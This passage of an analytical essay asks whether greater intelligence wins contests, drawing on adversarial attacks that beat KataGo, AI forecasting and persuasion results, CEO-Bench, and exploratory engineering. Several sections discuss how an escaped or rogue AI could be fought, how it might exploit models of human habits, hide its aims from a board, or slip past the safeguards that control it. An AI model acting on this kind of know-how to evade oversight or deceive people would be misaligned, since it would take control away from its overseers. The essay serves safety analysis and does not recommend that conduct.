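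A person can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, according to the project's page *Human games*. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose against anyone. This reverses titotal's experiment, because here the stronger player had the big head start and still lost.

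Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win none. People who adapted its strategy did much better and beat several other leading programs.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

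Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which was to train on examples of the attack. A new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, far more than KataGo needs to outplay humans. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The third defence replaced the kind of neural network KataGo uses with a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of games at the same number of visits.

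Each defended version learned to resist the attacks it had seen using little computing power, and new attacks tended to become less reliable when KataGo searched more. One adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the attacker could keep adapting, often with a small fraction of the computing power that the defender had used. In the nine-round experiment, though, the attacking side needed 18 times as much computing power as the defending side, which suggests that ways of generating attacks with less computing power would help defenders too. Tseng and colleagues also propose programs that keep learning while an opponent probes them.

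There seems to be no comparable public test of KataGo's 2026 versions, so it is unclear how well they would hold up. The latest major release supports transformer networks, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect that a change of design alone will remove the weakness.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news story. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, adds that KataGo could not calculate during Shin's turns. In its account of the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and then protected his lead. It describes no ring trap in that game. Shin said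 afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing.

Shin's approach resembles titotal's exchanges and the winning endgames in Jerusalem, because in each case the less skilled player had more material and simplified the game. The nearest equivalent in a conflict with an AI would be a blunt measure that leaves it few replies, such as cutting the power to its data centre. A long struggle fought through software, markets and persuasion would give the more intelligent side many more chances.

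### Blind spots on both sides

KataGo's defeats show that a superintelligence could have a fatal weakness, even one that an amateur would never have, but people could not count on finding it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years without exploiting these flaws, as far as Wang and colleagues know. A program found them by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo whose network it could inspect at every move. An escaped AI would not give its opponents this access, and it might change after its first defeat.

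But its developers would have had that access before it escaped. They can copy the model, query it as often as they like and train other systems to defeat it. The Go attacks also worked against programs the adversary had never played, so a weakness in an earlier model might persist in its successor. These are reasons to search for such weaknesses before release, while the model is still in a laboratory and a failed attack does no harm.

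An AI could use the same method against people. The Leela odds bots and the Go adversaries both won their upsets by training against a model of a particular opponent, which for the Leela bots was a human player. Human habits change slowly, and an AI could learn a great deal about them from what people have written. But *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, quoted in the LessWrong post, argues that early powerful systems would be at a disadvantage because they could not practise against the safeguards around them. A human team testing those safeguards can try again after a failure, but an AI that fails may be caught.

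titotal's hope that a weaker, controllable AI could defeat a rogue one depends on the defender having no such flaw. Its average performance would not settle this, since KataGo's was superb. Nor would its own confidence, which stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost. Keeping the defender's network secret would make an attack harder but not impossible, as the human wins against closed programs show. Several defenders trained in similar ways might all fail together. A better test would be to give a separate team full access to the defender and enough computing power to keep adapting its attacks, and to see how much it must spend to win.

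People could also help such a defender directly. A Go player of modest strength who had learned the ring pattern could see the danger while KataGo still rated the game as won, and would be right to overrule it. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, a human can add almost nothing to an engine.

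## Forecasting contests and company strategy: does skill decide outcomes outside games?

In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine regularly beat engines playing alone. This ended only when engines became much stronger. Barak and Edelman mention this history in a footnote to their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect people to stay useful for far longer in running companies and countries, where events are harder to predict than in chess.

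Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by the goals they pursue. A short-term goal ends in something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's output over a generation or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out. Because people will have short-term AI to help them, Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has long-term goals with people who use short-term AI, rather than with people alone. They argue that humanity would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than short-term ones in several key fields. Otherwise people could keep up by using short-term AI, which is safer.

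### Planning further ahead than anyone can predict

Weather forecasting shows why they doubt that long-term AI would have such a lead. A few days ahead, a large computer model easily beats a simple rule such as expecting average weather for the season. Further ahead the model's lead shrinks, and eventually it does no better than the rule. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows at a steady rate, say doubling every D days. A forecast then stays useful for about T days, where

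T = D × log2(tolerable error / initial error)

If errors double every two days and the initial error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays usable for about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend that only to about 40. Barak and Edelman claim that small differences at the start can change how economies and wars turn out, though not that either meets the formal definition of chaos. They conclude that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer.

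That conclusion holds for plans that someone must fix in advance. But the driver in Yudkowsky's example reaches the airport without predicting the traffic, because he corrects his route as he goes. An executive can likewise change a price after seeing the week's sales. Success then depends on responding well and quickly to news, which requires forecasting days or weeks ahead, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strong over short periods. If neither people nor an AI can see ten years ahead, shorter-range skills such as hacking and engineering matter more to who wins, and people will need short-term AI that is good and reliable enough to match their opponent's.

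Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company could use AI. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and makes a recommendation with a reason people can understand, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People then decide. In the second, an AI chief executive chooses a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of possible replies. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly for a long time before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would accept one.

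Few human chief executives work that way either. An AI could run a company much as they do, by setting, explaining and revising targets, while keeping some aims secret. Barak and Edelman considered an AI with superhuman intuition for business, but found no support for the idea in the deep learning of 2022. A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one strategy that people can't match, so general doubts about elaborate strategies don't settle the question.

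### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

For evidence from human careers, Barak and Edelman reprint averages from Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched men's cognitive scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests with their later occupations and earnings.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
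| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Executives and politicians earn more than doctors and economists but score lower on the cognitive test. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. But doctors also score far below that level, although they name medicine as an occupation that demands more cognitive skill. The test cannot measure that level, because scores run from 1 to 9 with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean.

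The averages show who gets each job, not how much a higher score improves performance in it. A comparison within one occupation comes closer to measuring that, and in the table it supports the opposite conclusion. Chief executives of larger companies have higher scores and pay on average. This could mean that ability matters more at the top of a large firm, or just that large firms attract people with better credentials.

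Barak and Edelman add that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. This argument is reasonable for human candidates, who differ modestly in test scores and greatly in experience, contacts and charm. But it is weak evidence about a candidate far outside the human range, such as one that could read every document in the company overnight or run as a thousand copies. Similarly, the wages of couriers who travel on foot might show that running speed hardly matters, but we couldn't use them to estimate the value of a van.

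### How close forecasting bots have come to professionals

Evidence about abilities beyond the human range has to come from AI itself. Such evidence can test a prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that in forecasting and persuasion, chance, or "irreducible error", leaves trained people little room to improve. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans, and especially teams that use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

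The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the most direct test. It puts the same questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines each group's answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On such a question, the head-to-head score is

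score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that bots averaged −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03 against professional forecasters in four successive contests from July 2024 to June 2025. They then scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 99.7%. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but the four best professionals each beat every bot.

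*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites bots' results in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the summer Cup's leaderboard for 20 August, which had a bot in first place and people in second and third. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

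A high place in the Cup depends partly on answering many questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, but also 37th of the 51 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. A single good result among hundreds of entrants can also be partly luck, so the team contest is better evidence of skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, since bots have matched trained humans but not clearly surpassed them. The bots' rapid gains are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI had little to add to this task. In some narrower fields, AI may already be ahead. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reports that the startup's forecasts of company earnings beat Wall Street's in 40 of 50 cases. However, companies tend to report slightly higher earnings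 than analysts predict, so a forecaster could win many of these comparisons by guessing a little higher than the analysts.

### A ceiling, or a point on a rising curve

Two forecasters with equal scores may both have reached the limit of what anyone can know, or one may be in the middle of overtaking the other. It is hard to tell which from the scores alone, because nobody knows where the limit lies.

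ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, illustrates the difficulty. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains that answering 50% to every question scores 50 on its accuracy scale, and an infallible oracle scores 100. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, score 68.9, the best AI system scores 68.8 and ordinary people score 62.8. Harford observes that all of them are closer to guesswork than to perfection, but a score of 100 may be out of reach for any forecaster. Before adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the formula is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared error. If events really have a 70% chance and nobody could know more, the ideal answer is 70%, B is 0.21 and the score is only about 54. The highest achievable score therefore depends on the questions, and could be well above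 69 or just over it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the adjustment for this gets less reliable with time, and promises a new round of human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although trials have found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair, and it is relevant here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

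Some of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from people. For half its questions, ForecastBench shows most entrants the current price on a prediction market, where traders bet on the answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that ForecastBench's own baseline models score 68.1 on these questions when they see the price and 51.5 when they do not. Of the 527 entrants he examined, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably did better once he allowed for the number of tests. A model that relies on the traders' price will tend to stop improving near the traders' accuracy, even if greater accuracy is possible.

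Later contests could separate the two explanations. If there is a ceiling, better models should stop gaining on the professionals even as they improve at other tasks; otherwise, the bots should pull ahead and stay there. One season of little change is not enough to establish a ceiling. In spring 2026, the margin of error on 99 questions was about 3.6 points either way, and narrowing it to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions. The contests should also have the professionals work as a team with AI tools, since that is the opponent in both essays. The autumn Cup, which Metaculus (2026) lists as running until 1 January 2027, will at least show whether bots can repeat their success.

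Barak and Edelman predict that a better forecaster's lead will shrink as the event gets further away. The Metaculus contests can't test this over longer periods because their questions resolve within months. A contest with questions due in a week, a year and five years could measure it directly, but would take five years to finish.

Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone acts. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about causes. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a poor economy after its victory doesn't show that the victory caused it. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change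 one thing and see what happens.

An AI that forecasts only as accurately as people do may still have a practical advantage. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI could work through the thousand or so combinations of ten yes-or-no factors for a slightly higher bill. An agent that can check every branch of a plan has an advantage over one that can check only three, even if both judge each branch equally well.

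### Persuading strangers at machine speed

AI has passed trained humans more clearly in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

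The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Then 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could study the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

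The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the measured difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. This resembles the handicap chess results, in which extra time helped the human far more than the engine. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in few real tasks. The debaters may well have been near the limit of what anyone could achieve with that many words, but nobody will hold an AI to human typing speed unless a rule requires it.

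None of this refutes their prediction as they worded it, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. In the last experiment the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of that kind because people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading a technician to bypass a safety check would be a different kind of test, and researchers cannot ethically run it with serious harm at stake. The results do weaken the reason behind the prediction, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be. They are also evidence against the view of Barak and Edelman, who doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation because even a clever adult struggles to persuade a dog to give up its bone.

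### Running a company for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) now also provides a rough test of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive. AI models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, each starting with $1 million and no customers. Each model set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large clients, and its score was the cash left at the end. It could not see how satisfied customers were or what they would pay, and had to infer both from sales records and social media posts. Tastes drifted, rivals improved, and mistakes often showed up only much later, when customers left.

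Most models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above their starting balance, and none did so consistently over three attempts. All of them earned less than a fixed set of rules that used no AI model.

The success of a simple rule against more sophisticated planning shows that a better strategy was available, so the market's unpredictability was not what held the models back. Chen and colleagues found that models did better if they were good at inferring hidden facts from noisy data and forecasting delayed effects, so more skill would have earned more money, at least in this simulation. Skill may earn less in real markets, because their rules change in ways that no program specifies and rival firms also have skilled managers.

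Barak and Edelman had also doubted that training could produce good long-term strategists. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would get through 500 steps. The many bankruptcies are consistent with this difficulty, though the three successes suggest that models can learn some of the necessary skills from other training.

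*AutoVend* (2026) lists half a dozen similar tests, mostly of a single shop or vending machine. In one of them, several AI agents compete with each other. Barak and Edelman proposed a different match, in which a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers would compete against one run entirely by AI. CEO-Bench could be used for a similar match because its random events can be repeated between runs. A person with AI tools and an AI working alone could each take over the same company on the same day.

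## Rockets and molecular machines: designs derived from known physics

The AI models in CEO-Bench had to estimate what customers wanted as their tastes changed. An engineer designing a rocket has an easier problem in one respect, because the strength of aluminium and the energy in a kilogram of fuel stay the same. We may therefore be able to answer some questions about a future technology long before anyone can build it. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology", calls the search for such answers exploratory engineering.

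LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that a design in exploratory engineering leads to an understanding of what a future factory could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. Drexler relies only on physical laws that scientists have already tested. Since nobody can test the device itself, he leaves generous safety margins, for example by assuming that a part is weaker than theory predicts and making it thicker. He also separates what is possible from when anyone will do it. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

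A crude design is enough to set a lower bound on what later engineers could do. If a crude rocket would reach orbit even on pessimistic assumptions, any later engineers who can make its parts can reach orbit too, and they may find a better design. Proving that something can never be done is much harder, because it requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of. Safety margins protect against errors in the numbers, but not against a kind of failure the designer has overlooked.

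Drexler's standard example is early rocketry. In a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he writes that nobody in the early twentieth century had the skills to build a large space vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure.

### Reaching orbit on paper

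Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the essential calculation in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903). He first dismissed balloons and cannons. To lift even a small instrument to 27 km, a modest balloon would need a skin five times lighter than cigarette paper. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower might fire a shell to 300 km, but the acceleration would make everything inside it about a thousand times heavier. A rocket could avoid this problem by accelerating gently over several minutes.

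A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards. Suppose it has mass m and expels gas at a speed v_e relative to itself. By conservation of momentum, its speed v rises as its mass falls:

m dv = −v_e dm

Dividing by m and adding up the gains, from the full mass m0 at launch to the empty mass m1, gives

Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To find how much fuel a given speed requires, turn the equation round:

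m0/m1 = e^(Δv/v_e)

Tsiolkovsky calculated the exhaust speed from chemistry. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases about 3,825 kilocalories for each kilogram of water it produces. If all that energy went into motion, the water would leave the rocket at 5,700 metres a second. Fuel weighing three times the rocket's empty weight (m0/m1 = 4) would then bring it close to orbital speed, and six times the empty weight (m0/m1 = 7) would bring it close to the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

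These figures ignore air and gravity. Clarke's *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (1945) put orbital speed at 8 km/s and added 2 km/s for air resistance and course corrections. The table below shows the mass ratio a rocket needs to gain 10 km/s at various exhaust speeds.

Its figures for gunpowder come from the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard. *Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959* (Sloop, 1978) reports that Goddard calculated in 1909 that 45 kg of hydrogen and oxygen could send 1 kg out of the Earth's gravity, and that gunpowder would take nearly 50 times as much. If only that 1 kg remains at the end, the mass ratios are 46 and about 2,250, which imply exhaust speeds of about 2.9 and 1.45 km/s for an escape speed of 11.2 km/s.

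| Propellant and estimate | Exhaust speed, km/s | m0/m1 needed for 10 km/s | Share of launch mass that is not fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, Tsiolkovsky | 5.7 | 5.8 | 17% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, Clarke's theoretical figure | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15% |
| Improved liquid fuels, Clarke's working assumption | 3.3 | 21 | 5% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, implied by Goddard | 2.9 | 31 | 3% |
| Gunpowder, implied by Goddard | 1.45 | 990 | 0.1% |

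Halving the exhaust speed squares the required mass ratio, which is why gunpowder performs so poorly as a rocket propellant. The tanks, engine and payload of a gunpowder rocket would together have to make up only a thousandth of its launch weight.

Clarke raised his mass ratio to 37 to allow for the speed a rocket loses to gravity as it climbs, and accepted that no single rocket could achieve it, even with liquid fuels. His solution was the "step-rocket", which drops each stage when its fuel runs out. The stages' speeds add up, so their mass ratios multiply, and three stages with a ratio of about 3.3 each are enough.

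In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, counts Tsiolkovsky's calculation as a success for exploratory engineering. It says he showed that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that solid fuels like gunpowder could not. The claim about solid fuels is much less secure. On paper, ten gunpowder stages with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of just over 1,000. In 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit using only solid fuels, although they were much better than gunpowder.

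Tsiolkovsky assumed that all the heat became motion. That is the best case and leaves no safety margin, so his calculation was not a strict lower bound on what rockets could do. Today's hydrogen engines reach exhaust speeds of about 4.5 km/s, which raises the required ratio from about 6 to about 9, and staged rockets can achieve that. Clarke was more careful, assuming 3.3 km/s when he thought 5.2 was theoretically possible. Tsiolkovsky himself wrote that a complete solution would take a thousand times more work than he had done.

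He was less reliable when he went beyond known physics. He noticed that lighter elements tend to release more energy when they combine, and extended this pattern to the ether, a substance that physicists of the time thought filled all space. He hoped for fuels incomparably more powerful than hydrogen, but the ether does not exist. He also misjudged the practical problems of using hydrogen, at first underestimating them and later overestimating them. In 1903 he thought liquefying hydrogen posed no special difficulty. By 1934, as Sloop records, he considered hydrogen unsuitable because it was hard to store and took up too much space. Engineers later overcame both problems, and a hydrogen-fuelled upper stage reached orbit in 1963.

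Epoch AI says Tsiolkovsky was 41 years early, counting to the first rocket that rose above 100 km. But reaching space is far easier than staying there. By Tsiolkovsky's own figures, a projectile needs only about 2.5 km/s to rise to 300 km, less than a third of orbital speed. It took 54 years to reach orbit, when the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957 (*Pioneers of Rocket Technology*, 1965).

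### Three relay stations and an atomic rocket

In 1945 a television transmitter covered an area only about a hundred miles across, and no chain of transmitters could cross an ocean. Arthur C. Clarke, later famous as a science-fiction writer, proposed solving this problem by putting a relay in orbit.

A satellite just above the atmosphere circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. The time increases as the radius of the orbit to the power 1.5, so an orbit 6.3 times as wide takes about 16 times as long, or 24 hours. A satellite that far out above the equator turns with the Earth and stays over the same spot. Three of them, spaced around the globe, could relay signals almost anywhere. Clarke estimated that each would need only about 1.2 kilowatts to broadcast to its whole side of the Earth, while London's television service used about three kilowatts to reach less than fifty miles. The rockets would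 have to be only twice as fast as ones already being designed.

The idea of communications satellites took less time to realize than Tsiolkovsky's. Clarke wrote in American Heritage that a satellite first relayed a broadcast, a message from President Eisenhower, in December 1958. Epoch AI counts about 19 years from the idea to satellites that could reliably connect distant parts of the world.

Clarke was right about the orbit but wrong about much of the rest. He imagined space stations with crews that regular rocket flights would relieve and resupply. He also thought atomic-powered rockets would probably arrive in less than twenty years, and concluded that long-distance relay chains on the ground were hardly worth much effort. A telephone company that took his advice would have had no substitute for those chains for more than a decade. Nobody could have worked out from his geometry when to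 stop building relay towers, since that depended on how fast engineers would work and what else governments would pay for.

### Factories that place molecules

Drexler used the same kind of argument for manufacturing. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. Assemblers could build many products, including more assemblers. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) instead described a desktop factory with tiny conveyors and positioning arms fixed in place. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) says that further study had shown free-standing, self-replicating machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. Stories about AI takeover still usually feature the older version.

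According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* claims that each device could perform more than a million operations per second, and that a one-kilogram object could be finished in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. The speed comes from the small size of the parts. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many strokes in the same time. At a million atoms a second, one device would place 10 billion atoms in 10,000 seconds, so a factory with one such device for every 10 billion atoms in it could copy itself in that time.

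These sums also show how reliable the chemistry would have to be. One error in every million operations would leave 10,000 faults among 10 billion atoms. The factory would have to prevent these faults, detect them or work despite them.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the chemistry could not work. According to the subtitle of his 2001 article in *Scientific American*, "the simple answer" to how soon people will see Drexler's robots "is never". He argued that a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site at once, and that there is no room for enough fingers to do this because the fingers are themselves made of atoms. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

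Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. Most of the dispute in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) was then about how to do chemistry without them. Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, which are molecular machines in living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted this but said that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water could make steel, silicon or most other modern industrial materials. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said a mechanical arm would bring two reactive molecules together in a dry chamber, where the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours as they do in any reaction. Unwanted reactions would be rare, he argued, because the wrong molecules would never meet.

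Smalley made his best argument in his last reply. He agreed that an arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Atoms must follow a particular path as bonds break and form, and enzymes guide them along it with a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms. He expected very few reactions to work by positioning alone. Drexler thought that chemists could use only the reactions that worked.

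So the dispute came down to whether that list is long enough to build a factory. General principles cannot settle this. Tsiolkovsky needed one equation and one exhaust speed, and people had been firing smaller rockets for centuries. Drexler needs many reactions to work with very few errors, followed by machinery that joins their products, and nobody has built a small dry factory to scale up. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (Soft Machines), the physicist Richard Jones accepts part of Drexler's case, that people can make machines out of single molecules, because cells are full of them. But he told Open Philanthropy that he doubted anyone could get from soft, wet machines like these to Drexler's hard ones.

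Smalley's "never" also went further than his evidence, because it covered every possible design and he had given reasons to doubt only one family of them. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed *Nanosystems* in 2006 and took neither side. It identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to Open Philanthropy, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or range of reactions such a system would achieve, and it recommended funding experiments. Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgment after twenty years, though it left his main claim unproved.

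### Money, progress and distance

The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, and by 2015 its annual budget was more than $1.5 billion. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that politicians who discussed the industry's potential were thinking of Drexler's molecular manufacturing. But most of the money went to particles, coatings, electronics and other small-scale science. Drexler complains that the organisers took care to spend "not one dime" on his idea, and Open Philanthropy found no focused programme to develop it.

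This makes Drexler's predictions hard to evaluate. He and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, told Open Philanthropy that a powerful form of the technology might be possible within a decade if it received substantial investment and researchers agreed on a route. Neither happened. Drexler blames the lack of progress partly on disagreement about whether the goal is feasible, while Jones mainly blames the difficulty of the science.

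Researchers have built some of the pieces. By 2006, Drexler could point to DNA strands that folded themselves into designed shapes containing a million atoms, and to new proteins that took weeks to design and make. Chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines such as tiny rotors, and the biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 prize for designing proteins. None of these is a factory that can make large objects to order, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still treated molecular nanotechnology as something for future AI systems to develop. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would help to end poverty and overcome disease in the 2020s. With three years of the decade left, this looks very unlikely without a sudden advance.

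The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, agrees with Drexler that physical law allows factories far better than today's, but thinks he is wrong about the timing. He argues that the physics is little guide to how quickly people will get them. Drexler's calculations are consistent with technology improving at its current rate for a few centuries, or ten times more slowly for millennia. Hanson points out that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, but this did not mean that the first country to industrialise would suddenly take over the world.

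Hanson guessed that progress in the 27 years after Drexler's first book had covered between 10% and 30% of the distance. At a constant pace, the rest would take between about 60 and 240 years, which he rounded to one to three centuries. A reader replied that the estimate was sound if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could speed up the work.

### How long would a billion expert AIs take?

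Epoch AI wants people to calculate how much faster superhuman AI would develop new technologies. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks researchers have worked hard on how capable such agents might become but have largely neglected how difficult the technologies are. It proposes defining a specific technology exactly, stating the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. The closest example it knows of is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plentiful robot labour could double within weeks.

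A simple model shows where such estimates could differ. Suppose a project would take people H years, and a fraction f of that time goes on experiments and construction that faster thinking cannot shorten. If AI does all the rest s times as fast, the project takes

T = H × [(1 − f)/s + f]

With H = 200 years, the middle of Hanson's range, and AI that works a hundred times as fast as people, the project takes about 22 years if f is 10% and about four years if f is 1%. To finish in two years, f could be at most 1% even if thinking took no time at all. Better scientists might lower f by needing fewer experiments and running more of them at once. But anyone who forecasts nanotechnology within two years of superhuman AI is still making a claim about how quickly the experiments can be done, as well as about how capable the AI will be.

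Epoch AI also considers the objection that forecasting a superintelligence is like a chess beginner predicting a grandmaster's moves. It replies with a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every mental task, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, even if nobody can foresee how.

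This is a good answer if the smarter systems are at least as good at every task the project needs and have the same access to equipment. We shouldn't assume they are that good, since KataGo fell into a trap that amateurs could see. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because smarter AIs might succeed even if the expert-level ones would fail. In that case, though, critics and supporters would know which extra abilities they were arguing about.

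### Predicting how an agent would behave

The unbuilt device can also be an AI system. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) reason from mathematical descriptions of agents to faults those agents would have. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every universe that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world, then chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. The full version would need infinite computing power, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard use finite versions. An approximation of AIXI has played Pac-Man.

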